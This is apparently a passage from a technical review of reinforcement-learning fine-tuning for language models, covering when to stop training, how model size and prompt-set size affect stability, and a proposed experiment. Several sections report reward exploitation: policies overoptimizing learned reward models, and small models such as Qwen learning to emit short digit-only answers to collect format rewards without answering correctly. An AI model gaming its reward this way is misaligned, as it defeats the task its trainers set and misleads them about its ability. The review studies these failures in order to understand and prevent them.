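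The last choice is when to stop training. Performance on held-out problems is a safer guide than saturation of the training reward, because some models improve substantially after the reward saturates. In the eight-prompt runs on mathematics and science by Rahman and colleagues, the two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models gained at most 3.3 points on related benchmarks after saturation, but the 9.9-point rise in the one-problem run came long after its training accuracy had levelled off. In the counting run that broke down, keeping the checkpoint that did best on held-out problems would have preserved the policy from step 150.

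Small prompt sets make this harder because they leave little to hold out. A tenth of 100 prompts is ten problems, and at 80% accuracy the standard error is about 13 points, too large to detect anything but a severe drop. It is better to collect a separate validation set of a few hundred problems, even if the training set stays small, and to track Pass@64 or a similar measure on it alongside average accuracy. In the runs on 616 similar problems, someone watching only average accuracy would have had no reason to stop.

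## Choosing the model: what parameter count changes

The one-problem runs used a model of 1.5 billion parameters, so their stability does not settle whether large models are unstable. A larger model could plausibly make training more or less stable. The effect is hard to study because most comparisons between sizes also change something else, usually the learning rate, the model family or how well the model performs before training.

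### Reasons to expect an effect

A larger model may need a smaller learning rate. *From log π to π* (2026), which covers models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, derives a rule for this. Suppose the gradient of every parameter has the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ in a model of any size, and the noise in different parameters is independent. With $N$ parameters the total variance is $N\sigma^2$, and an update with learning rate $\eta$ has variance $\eta^2 N\sigma^2$. Keeping that constant requires

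$$\eta \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}},$$

so the 14B model gets about a third of the 1.5B model's learning rate. Using the same rate for both would make the larger model's updates noisier. The rule could be too cautious, though, because a larger model spreads a step of a given total size over more weights, so each weight moves less.

Larger models may also be better at finding flaws in a reward. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes this as a general tendency of more capable agents. It would apply to an incomplete set of unit tests as well as to a learned reward model.

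Larger models also make the training software more complicated. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on 32 GPUs and a 32B model on 256, splitting the work within each layer of the larger model across eight GPUs. Every extra split adds a place where copies of the weights can get out of sync or rounding can differ. Many of the largest models are also mixture-of-experts models. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the most extreme disagreements between sampler and trainer were much larger in these models than in an ordinary model.

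There is also reason to expect larger models to be more stable, because they usually start with more correct rollouts. If a small model solves each prompt 1% of the time and a large one 30% of the time, then with eight rollouts per prompt, 92% of the small model's groups produce no update, compared with 6% of the large model's. This advantage depends on the prompts, because when the large model nearly always solves a problem, most of its groups for that problem also produce no update.

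A larger model may also need to change its behaviour less to earn the same reward. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that larger models have more room to adjust their parameters and raise reward at a smaller KL distance.

### Policy size and learned reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran an early test of whether larger policies exploit a reward more. They trained GPT-3 policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters with PPO and no KL penalty. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, trained the policies against these smaller models, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy learned to exploit the smaller model's mistakes,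 which is called overoptimization.

With $d$ for the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

which peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, so the policy could move further before its real quality fell. Gao and colleagues expected a larger policy to have the opposite effect and reach the peak sooner. Instead, the two policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between the score they were trained on and the gold score. The reward model in this comparison had 12 million parameters. A policy 500 times its size exploited it no more than a policy 100 times its size, and the results were similar with a 3B reward model.

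The 6B policy had a lower KL distance than the 1.2B policy after the same number of steps, which supports the idea that larger models move less per step. Since only two sizes were compared, the trend might differ at other sizes. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the pattern might not hold for models that can.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, extended the range to 200 billion parameters, but they measured how much training helped rather than how stable it was. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks fell from 4.4% for a 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B one. The gain also shrank with policy size under a 200B reward model. They call this inverse scaling, but it is weak evidence about stability because a larger policy starts with higher scores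 and has less left to gain. The 6B policy in the GPT-3 experiment likewise gained less without overoptimizing more.

Later work gives more reason to look for the limit in the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL distance the policy may move. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further brings no benefit. Raising $M$ from 10,000 to 100,000 would improve the best achievable performance by only about 12%. Policy size does not appear in the formula, which fits the measurements closely ($R^2$ of 97% to 99%).

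Small models can also exploit rewards, but in cruder ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model, and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length.

### Three sizes with and without a reference model

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) compared three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on a summarization task. In one set of runs, they subtracted the usual KL penalty from the reward. In the other, they dropped the reference model and added a bonus for high entropy, divided by the length of the summary so that writing more would not increase the bonus.

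| Model | KL penalty | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |
| 2.8B | Stable | Overoptimized | Overoptimized at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6.9B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |

The 2.8B model was the hardest to train, so instability did not simply grow with size. The 6.9B model was stable with the KL penalty, moving only a short KL distance, and behaved much like the 1B model without it. Each run had one seed, but the 2.8B model failed with all six strengths of entropy bonus, so an unlucky seed probably doesn't explain the result. The cause could still be something peculiar to that one pretrained model.

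The choice of penalty mattered more than size in these runs. The KL penalty pulls a drifting policy back toward the reference, whereas the entropy bonus rewards the policy for making its own tokens less probable, and that reward keeps growing as the policy drifts. Tighter clipping did not make up for this. At 2.8B, even with a clipping range of 0.0001, the KL distance between successive policies kept increasing and the run eventually overoptimized.

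Safe KL distances also differed between models. Without the reference model, the KL distance of the 1B and 6.9B policies grew steadily and the policies did not immediately collapse, but the 2.8B policy was severely overoptimized at similar distances. In the GPT-3 experiment, however, both sizes peaked at almost the same distance. A KL limit that works for one model is therefore only a starting guess for another, even within the same family.

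### Repeated runs at 7B and 32B

Most comparisons between model sizes use one run per setting, so they cannot measure how much results vary between runs. The programming study by Zheng, Chambon and colleagues is an exception, with three seeds for each of three of its settings at both 7B and 32B. The settings differed in how large the test inputs could be. Models earned a reward of 1 for a program that passed the tests and 0 otherwise.

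After 6,000 steps, the 32B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition programming problems, had a standard deviation of 0.5 points or less. For example, it scored 61.7 ± 0.5% with only small inputs in the tests and 61.6 ± 0.2% with all the tests. The spread at 7B was about 0.7 to 1.0 points. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues take this as a sign that smaller models are more sensitive to initialization.

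That may be right, but the two models differed in more than size. The 7B model was a version of Qwen2.5 that they had fine-tuned on public mathematics and programming data, while the 32B model was Meta's CWM, which had different pretraining and fine-tuning. Also, with only three seeds, the true standard deviation could easily be half the measured one or several times as large.

In the 32B runs with all the tests, the overall score was steady between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but results on hard problems also varied more than that score suggests. The share of hard problems on which the model gave a wrong answer or crashed varied by 3.3 points, and the share on which it ran out of time or memory varied by 0.9. Even if these two shares had always moved in opposite directions, their sum would have varied by at least 2.4 points.

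The study used a learning rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for both the 7B and 32B models. The square-root rule would have given the 32B model less than half that rate, yet its runs were at least as steady as the 7B model's. However, the shared rate is about a seventh of the one used for DeepSeekMath, so it may have been well below the point where problems begin. In that case, the runs would not show whether the two models differ in the highest rate they can tolerate.

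### When starting ability or family explains the difference

In several newer studies, larger models did better. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared agents of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters under four reward designs. Under all four, the 7B model learned faster, had a smoother training curve and reached a higher success rate. When only complete success earned a reward, the 1.5B model showed barely any clear upward trend early in training.

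*Technical Report* (2025), on adapting models to the programming language Q, similarly reports that under its GRPO setup, the 1.5B model's pass rates typically fell, while the 14B and 32B models improved.

Starting ability could account for most of this. A model that rarely completes a task gets few informative groups, so each update depends heavily on a small number of lucky rollouts. Giving the small model easier tasks, so that both models started with the same success rate, would separate the effect of size from that of starting ability, but neither comparison did this. In the runs by Tan and colleagues, scores on held-out problems rose with every increase in size from 0.5B to 72B, but a higher starting point could produce that pattern without any difference in stability.

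A model that already performs a task well can also have too little to gain from reinforcement learning. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (2026) trained web-browsing agents of 4 to 8 billion parameters on tasks they had largely mastered through supervised fine-tuning. In 18 runs with different learning rates, KL penalties, seeds, starting points and clipping, no setting credibly improved the success rate. A middle learning rate made the agent worse, and a high one made it collapse.

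To find where the damage was, the researchers transplanted groups of trained weights between versions of the model. They traced the milder decline to the attention and feed-forward layers, which do most of the model's computation, but could not trace the collapse to any single group. The weights that represent individual tokens changed the most, but these changes had no effect on the failure. So a large change in the weights is a poor guide to where a run went wrong, which is another reason for caution about rules that keep the total size of an update constant.

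Models of the same size can behave differently. In *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), InternLM3-8B-Instruct consistently collapsed under plain GRPO, despite extra data filtering and tuning. An 8B Llama model that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 did not have this problem. If the only comparison had been between InternLM at 8B and Qwen at 4B, the collapse could easily have been mistaken for an effect of size.

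The clearest recent evidence against larger models concerns lost variety. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that negative interference, in which learning to solve some problems makes correct answers to others less likely, was more severe in Qwen2.5-Math-7B than in the 1.5B version. After GRPO, the 7B model could solve fewer problems than the 1.5B model when each had many attempts. This comparison is cleaner than most because both models come from one family. The 7B run did not diverge, but it had a problem that average accuracy would not reveal.

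Learning rate is the hardest confounder to remove. Giving both sizes the same rate may put one closer to its limit for stable training, and scaling the rate by a formula assumes where those limits are. A fair test would train each size at a range of learning rates, with several seeds, and compare how wide the stable range is. It would also match model families and starting success rates. None of these studies did all of this, so they cannot show that parameter count itself makes runs more or less stable.

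### How very small models fail

Reinforcement learning fails often enough on models below about a billion parameters that some developers avoid it altogether. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) looked for the causes in five models of 70 to 410 million parameters. They used PPO to train each model separately on children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia text, for a total of 15 combinations of model and dataset.

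One cause was a bug in some versions of the training library, which loaded the LoRA weights as frozen, so the run sampled answers and calculated a loss but the policy never changed. Haque and colleagues fixed this by merging the fine-tuned LoRA weights into the model and attaching a new trainable set. The bug does not depend on model size, although someone who expects a small model to learn little may be slower to notice it.

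Another problem was numerical. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, importance ratios exceeded one million within the first few updates when the software used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Clipping does not limit the effect of such a large ratio on a token in a bad rollout.

Haque and colleagues attribute the huge ratios to subtracting two nearly equal log probabilities, which loses precision. That can only be part of the explanation. Near −10, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding two log probabilities of that size changes the probability ratio by about 6% at most. A ratio of one million requires the log probabilities to differ by 13.8. Larger errors must have built up earlier in the calculation, or the two sets of weights must really have given very different probabilities.

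To fix this, they ran the whole PPO stage in 32-bit precision and skipped any small batch whose average ratio exceeded 5. They tested both changes together, on one 70M model, so it is unclear how much the higher precision contributed. The 7B and 32B programming runs used bfloat16 for training without this failure.

In the remaining failure, the policy collapsed into incoherent text when extreme rewards pushed it toward answers to which the reference model assigned very low probability. To prevent this, Haque and colleagues standardized the rewards, clipped them at three standard deviations, and restored the previous weights whenever an update produced an invalid number. With all the fixes in place, all 15 runs finished.

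Whether training then helped depended more on the starting model's fluency than on its size. After PPO, the 410M Pythia model beat its starting version an estimated 59.9% of the time on stories but 39.9% of the time on Wikipedia text. Before PPO, its perplexity was 6.5 on the stories and 25.4 on the Wikipedia text. All five combinations of model and dataset with a win rate above 52% started with a perplexity below 20. Three combinations that did not improve, all on news articles, also started below 20, so fluency alone was not enough. Haque and colleagues ran each combination once and estimated the win rates with the same reward models they used to train the policies.

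Le, Do and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of collapse in GRPO runs on school mathematics problems in *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*. They rewarded correct answers and also gave smaller rewards, which were easier to earn, for format, such as including a whole number or using the right tags. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a test of such problems, before training and at the last checkpoint, with the standard deviation over three seeds. The last column shows results with an added reward for resembling past successes and avoiding past mistakes.

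| Model | Before training | Standard GRPO | With memory reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 27.8% | 27.5 ± 6.3% | 33.7 ± 2.5% |
| Falcon3-1B-Instruct | 32.9% | 10.9 ± 4.6% | 34.0 ± 0.6% |
| Llama3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.3% | 36.2 ± 0.3% | 40.5 ± 1.1% |

Falcon quickly learned to earn the format rewards but made no progress on correctness. Qwen sometimes shortened its answers to about ten tokens of almost nothing but digits, which satisfied the whole-number reward. GRPO makes it easy for a weak model to learn the format rewards without learning to answer correctly. If a model answers correctly 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no correct answer. Only the format rewards differ within those groups, and GRPO gives them as much influence as correctness would have had, as in the example of the easy counting problems.

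Falcon had the highest accuracy before training, so low mathematical ability is not the whole explanation. Even a model that can solve the problems may fail to earn the training reward. Llama scored 26.3% on the test before training, but earned no reward for correctness during training until Le and colleagues added a worked example to each prompt.

The reward design mattered. None of the runs with the full memory reward collapsed, although they used the same models and data. The two 1B models had opposite outcomes under standard GRPO, with spreads of 4.6 and 0.3 points. This difference between model families is far larger than the difference between the 7B and 32B programming models.

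The training objective can matter as much as model size. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B scored near zero on a graph-colouring task after 300 steps of GRPO. An alternative objective reached about 0.96 with the same model and 16 rollouts per prompt, so the model was large enough to learn the task.

### Using a small model to test a large run

Developers often tune a recipe on a small model because failed runs use less compute there, and this can work well when the recipe is built for stability. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) applied its recipe, ScaleRL, to an 8B model and to Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. Progress was equally predictable in both, and the larger model showed no signs of instability. ScaleRL keeps components that seem redundant in a single setting because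 they prevent problems in others, so the result does not show that plain GRPO would transfer as well.

Çağatan and Akgün found a fix for overoptimization that worked at 1B parameters but not at 2.8B. When they reversed the entropy bonus to reward the policy for low entropy, the 1B Pythia model stopped overoptimizing even at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. At 2.8B, small values of the reversed bonus stalled learning and large ones caused overoptimization again, a failure that tests on the 1B model alone would not have revealed.

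Small-model tests are therefore better for finding faults in the reward and the code than for choosing final settings. The learning rate and KL limit need short trial runs at the target size, including at least one with a learning rate high enough to make training unstable, to show how much margin the chosen settings leave. A learning-rate schedule that responds to signs of instability can add some protection. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that lowering the learning rate when average answer length surges stabilized runs at several model sizes.

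Before choosing a model, it is worth running the 16-attempt prompt-filtering test on each candidate, using a few hundred of the training prompts and the same token limit and answer checker as in training. The share of prompts with both correct and incorrect answers shows how much signal each model would get at the start. A larger model that already solves nearly everything may need harder prompts, and a smaller one that solves almost nothing may first need supervised fine-tuning.

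## Judging model size against prompt count

People who worry about training large models on small prompt sets usually hypothesize that, with all other settings equal, a run is more likely to diverge when the policy has more parameters per distinct prompt. If $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of distinct prompts, the risk should rise with $N/D$. Making the model ten times as large would then add as much risk as cutting the prompt set to a tenth of its size. Because the hypothesis is about divergence, evidence of overfitting does not establish it.

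### The argument from supervised learning

In supervised learning, a network with far more parameters than examples can store the examples without learning a general rule. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, found a mild form of this when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Test accuracy was 75.6% after three passes through the data and 76.4% after ten, but the perplexity of the reference solutions to the test problems more than quadrupled between those points. They call this over-memorization, where the model still reaches the right answer but gives very low probability to other valid solutions.

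Over-memorization lowered average accuracy on six less similar benchmarks from 60.2% to 58.1% and made the model less robust to a harmless sentence added to the prompt. This happens because the training objective raises the probability of each token in the reference solution and lowers that of every alternative. Repeated passes over the data keep lowering the probability of the alternatives.

Among Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the larger ones had lower test perplexity early in training, but their perplexity rose faster when training went on too long. Training more of the weights also raised perplexity. The effect of dataset size was less clear, since the same pattern appeared with 5,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples. Accuracy held up in these comparisons, so they support a link between size and memorisation but do not settle whether size is also linked to divergence.

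Older experiments on game-playing agents, by contrast, suggest that larger networks can generalize better. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019) trained agents on a platform game with program-generated levels. The agents overfitted even to large sets of levels, but a larger network did better on levels it had not seen. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song et al., 2019) also found that extra parameters could improve generalization. Those networks started from random weights, so the results apply only loosely to pretrained language models.

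### Seven model sizes on the same problems

Tan and colleagues varied model size and the amount of data. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, ordered from easy to hard. They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of each size and repeated every configuration three times. All runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

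Their measure of performance was test loss, $L$, the share of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong. It closely followed

$$\log L(N,D) = -k(N)\log D + E(N), \qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}.$$

Here $E(N)$ sets the level of the curve for each model size, and $k(N)$ is the rate at which loss falls as data increases. As models grow, that rate approaches a ceiling, $K_{\max}$, and it reaches half of that ceiling at $N_0$ parameters. A fit to the early part of training for the base models gives a $K_{\max}$ of 0.135 and an $N_0$ of 11.5 billion. With those constants, ten times as much data cuts the loss by about 1% at 0.5B, 11% at 7B and 24% at 72B, and the limit for an infinitely large model is about 27%.

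The formula explained more than 99% of the variation, and constants fitted on models up to 32B predicted the 72B curve well. The same form fitted Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B. But $D$ is the number of problems a run has processed so far, which rises with the number of updates, so the law does not separate the benefit of new problems from that of more training.

The experiment that repeated problems while keeping the total fixed did separate them. Each smaller set kept the same mix of difficulty, and overfitting appeared at 100 repetitions but not at 25. Cutting the set to a twenty-fifth of its size multiplies the parameters per prompt by 25, so a large change in the ratio did little harm. The paper does not break this result down by model size, so it is unclear whether a 72B model can train on as much repetition as a small one without overfitting.

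The paper reports no diverged runs. If none of the 42 main Qwen runs failed, the average failure rate was probably below about 7%. The 12 runs at 32B and 72B alone would only rule out failure rates above about 22%. The paper does not explain how it would have treated a failed run, so it might not mention a run that crashed and was restarted. Still, the shared learning rate makes this a fairly demanding test for the largest models, because the square-root rule would have given the 72B model a twelfth of the 0.5B model's rate.

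One result supports the suspicion about size. For the Llama models, the average standard deviation between repeats grew from 0.8 points at 1B to 1.4 at 3B, 2.6 at 8B and 4.2 at 70B. If each run answered the 500 test problems once, random variation in the sampled answers could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points, so the 70B runs probably did differ from one another. The Qwen models showed no such trend beyond 7B, and their spread never exceeded 1.5 points. With three repeats per size, the Llama trend is worth following up but is weak evidence on its own.

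### Parameters per prompt in six runs

Even the 72B model had only about 1.4 million parameters per prompt when training on 50,000 problems. Runs on small prompt sets reach much higher ratios. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 80 tasks in improving a machine-learning program, for example by checking the data for missing values before changing the model. They used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. They trained without a KL penalty.

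The table compares these runs with the one-problem run by Wang and colleagues and the 7B runs by Cheng and colleagues. The runs by Cheng and colleagues covered a range of compute budgets, so they have no single number of steps.

| Model and prompt set | Parameters per prompt | Rollouts per prompt per step | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 1 problem | 1.5 billion | 1,024 | 1,860 | Gibberish on the training problem after about 1,400 steps; test score held |
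| 35B, 80 tasks | 438 million | 8 | 100 | Improved |
| 8B, 80 tasks | 100 million | 8 | 100 | Improved |
| 7B, 500 problems | 14 million | 256 | Varied | Best setting for this set |
| 7B, 500 problems | 14 million | 512 | Varied | Overfitted |
| 7B, 6,000 problems | 1.2 million | 512 | Varied | Best setting for this set |

None of the six runs diverged, so the table can't show what predicts divergence. For overfitting, the number of parameters per prompt was a poor indicator. The 35B run had 31 times as many parameters per prompt as the 7B run that overfitted, yet its success rate on unseen tasks rose from 44.4% to 69.2%. Three seeds averaged 68.7%, so the gain didn't depend on one lucky run. The two runs on 500 problems also had different outcomes despite having the same number of parameters per prompt.

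The total number of rollouts per prompt fits the results better. It combines the third and fourth columns with how often each prompt comes up. The agents sampled only 80 rollouts per task over the whole run, while the one-problem policy sampled 1.9 million. If the 7B runs last 1,000 steps with 32 prompts per step, then with 6,000 problems and 512 rollouts per prompt, each problem gets about 2,700 rollouts in total. With 500 problems, each gets about 16,400 at 256 rollouts per prompt and 32,800 at 512, the setting that overfitted.

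There is no general threshold, however, because the policy trained on one problem took far more rollouts than that before its answers broke down. The recipes also differ in model, task and reward, so the six rows can only suggest an ordering.

The agent runs lasted only 100 updates, so they are a weaker test of stability than their ratios of parameters to prompts suggest. The 4B model trained on 100 easy counting problems was still doing well at step 150 and broke down later. That run had 40 million parameters per prompt, fewer than either agent run. The run on 100 mixed counting problems had the same ratio but stayed stable, so the ratio cannot explain why only one of the two failed.

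Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sail problem, which allows a small comparison across both model size and prompt count. The six-benchmark average was lower with that problem alone than with the full pool, by 0.9 points for the 1.5B model and 2.6 points for the 7B model (40.2% against 42.8%). With four problems, the 7B model reached 42.5%. The single problem may have suited the 7B model less well because Wang and colleagues chose it using the 1.5B model. These are also best-checkpoint scores, so they don't show what happened later in each run.

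### Why parameter count may be the wrong measure

Parameter count measures how much a model could store, while a reinforcement learning run may give it very little to store. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per rollout. For a policy that succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at a 50% success rate, 0.29 at 5% and 0.08 at 99%. A run with 100 updates and 64 rollouts per update can get at most 6,400 bits from such a reward, or 800 bytes. That is tiny beside billions of parameters.

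Supervised examples carry far more information than rewards do. If a model has a perplexity of 2 on a reference solution, each token carries one bit on average, so a 300-token solution carries 300 bits. Memorising reference solutions therefore takes much more capacity than memorising which sampled answers earned a reward. Repeating a prompt in a supervised run also trains the model on the same solution again, whereas in a reinforcement learning run the model samples new answers.

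The one-bit limit depends on the reward, and graded scores at many points in a rollout can carry much more than one bit. In a control run by Yu and colleagues, the 35B model received only a right-or-wrong reward for the finished task and reached 48.0%. The run that reached 69.2% added a score for every tool call, called SPICE, which measures how much more probable the sampled call becomes when the model also has a summary of a verified solution.

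The limit is also more relevant to overfitting than to divergence. Each update depends on both the reward and the tokens the policy happened to sample, and this randomness can move the weights far without teaching the model anything about the task. Too little information in the reward could even make a run less stable, if noise makes up most of each update.

Many runs also train only a small share of the weights. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 trains 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. Counting only trained weights would cut the ratio in the failed 4B run from 40 million per prompt to about 1 million. That run still broke down, so having few trained weights per prompt does not guarantee stability either. For the 35B agent, counting only the parameters used for each token gives about 38 million per task, which is lower than the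 8B agent's ratio.

A KL penalty can restrict how a policy uses its capacity, because it penalizes changes in the output probabilities regardless of how many weights produced them. But it does not explain the stability of the small-set runs. Yu and colleagues had turned it off, and when Wang and colleagues added it to training on the sail problem, the best MATH-500 score fell only from 71.4% to 70.8%.

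### Generalization bounds without a parameter count

A mathematical result from July 2026 replaces the number of parameters with the amount of information in the trained update. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived a lower limit on the average reward $R$ that a trained policy will earn on new prompts. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

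$$R \ge \hat R-\Delta\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $\hat R$ is the average reward on the $m$ training prompts with $n$ sampled answers each, and $\Delta$ is the range of the reward. $C$ is the number of bits needed to write down the difference between the trained and original models in a code chosen in advance. A 4B model and a 400B model get the same guarantee if they have the same training reward and their updates compress to the same size.

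Making $C$ small enough is difficult. An ordinary LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-4B, the model Zhu and colleagues studied, was too large to give a useful guarantee. They therefore trained one with reinforcement learning, trained a much smaller adapter to imitate it, and rounded each number in the small adapter to one of five values. The result kept 84% to 97% of the first model's accuracy, so an update that takes few bits to describe can hold most of what the first run learned. Finding such an update was harder, since training the small adapter directly with reinforcement learning earned about 10% less reward.

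They did this for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using about 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts for each. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's and 6 to 11 points below the accuracy they measured.

The guarantee depends heavily on the number of prompts. For an update of 5,000 bits, with 64 answers per prompt, a reward between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the formula subtracts about 7 points from the training reward when there are 456,285 prompts, the size of the mathematics set. With 500 prompts it subtracts 210 points, which leaves no guarantee. Reducing that to 10 points would require the update to fit in about three bits. This method therefore cannot show that training on 500 prompts generalizes well, though such training may still do so.

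The proof assumes that the training prompts are independent draws from one distribution and that new prompts come from the same distribution. Agent tasks built from shared sources break the first assumption, and deployment on a different kind of task breaks the second. Zhu and colleagues also note that nobody has shown that such strong compression works on much larger models.

The bound applies to a finished policy, whatever happened during training. Even a policy ruined by divergence satisfies it, with a low reward on both training prompts and new ones. The result is therefore a good reason to drop parameters per prompt as a measure of overfitting and consider bits of update per prompt instead, but it doesn't settle the question about divergence.

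### Collapse after repeated passes over fixed answers

The clearest case of repeated failure with small prompt sets comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains on stored answers without sampling new ones. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained six programming models on 8,321 stored programs for 609 problems. Most of the problems had written solutions that either passed or failed the tests, and programs that crashed or would not compile received lower rewards. The researchers updated all the weights over ten passes through the data.

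The table shows the share of problems solved on MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python tasks, at the learning rate that worked best for each model.

| Model | Batch size | Learning rate | Before | Peak (pass) | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 6 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 48% (4) | 2% |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 6 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 56% | 57% (5) | 57% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13% | 54% (2) | 0% |
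| DeepSeek 6.7B | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% | 34% (4) | 11% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 9% (1) | 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 64% | 79% (1) | 0% |

DeepSeek 1.3B didn't collapse at its best learning rate, but only because that rate was so low that training barely changed the model. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it also fell to zero on the seventh pass. Models of every size therefore collapsed, from under 1 million parameters per problem to more than 11 million.

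Larger models collapsed sooner at the same learning rate. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, Qwen 0.5B first reached zero on pass 7, Qwen 1.5B on pass 5, DeepSeek 6.7B on pass 3 and CodeLlama 7B on pass 2. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the models also differed in batch size. Anand and colleagues gave the larger models smaller batches to fit them on one GPU, which means more updates per pass and more noise in each update. That alone could have made the larger models collapse first.

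The fixed answers are a likely cause of the collapse. When a stored program has a negative advantage, the objective keeps improving as the program's probability falls toward zero. In ordinary GRPO, a policy that has learned to avoid a wrong answer rarely samples it again, so training stops pushing its probability down. Offline training continues to do so because it reuses the same wrong program on every pass.

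Measurements from the runs fit this account. Anand and colleagues tracked the gap between the model's score for its top-ranked token and its score for the token in the stored program. The gap started near zero and widened, usually faster for wrong programs than for correct ones. They then replaced the stored programs but kept the same 609 problems, starting from a Qwen 0.5B checkpoint that solved 42% of MBPP. The gap returned to nearly zero, and the model solved 46% after one pass. The benefit faded as the new programs were reused, and nine passes later the model solved only 1%.

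In that test, the number of prompts stayed the same, but the answers varied in how closely they matched the current policy, which parameters per prompt does not measure. Runs that sample fresh rollouts at every step avoid most of this mismatch, which helps explain why they are stable on small prompt sets.

### A crossed experiment

Testing the hypothesis properly requires varying model size and prompt count independently. A suitable grid would combine models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters from one family with sets of 150, 700 and 3,200 problems. Pairing 1.5B with 150 problems, 7B with 700 and 32B with 3,200 gives about 10 million parameters per prompt each time. If this ratio determines the risk of divergence, these three pairs should diverge equally often, and the 32B model on 150 problems, with 213 million parameters per prompt, should diverge most often.

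The results could then go into a simple model of the probability $p$ that a run diverges:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\log N-c\log D.$$

The hypothesis requires $b$ and $c$ to be positive and equal. If only $b$ is positive, model size matters regardless of the number of prompts. If only $c$ is positive, the problem is the small prompt set.

Every run should use the same batch size, number of rollouts per prompt and number of updates, and divergence should be defined before the runs begin. A fair comparison of sizes also requires matching starting success rates and testing each size at several learning rates, including some close to the point where training starts to fail.

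Repeats matter more here than in most experiments because the outcome is a rare event. If a setting diverges in 20% of runs, there is about a 50% chance of seeing no failures in three runs, and about an 11% chance in ten. Testing nine combinations of model size and prompt count, each with three learning rates and ten seeds, would take 270 runs. Starting with the four corners of the grid, which pair the smallest and largest values of each variable, would take 120 runs and could be enough to detect a large effect.

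With the number of updates fixed, each problem in the smallest set gets 21 times as many rollouts as each problem in the largest. An apparent effect of prompt count could therefore be due to repetition. Extending some runs on the largest set to 21 times as many updates would separate the two. If those runs start to diverge once each problem has had as many rollouts as in the smallest set, the cause is more likely to be prolonged training than a shortage of distinct prompts.

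## Setting the update: learning rate, batch size, clipping, KL penalty and entropy

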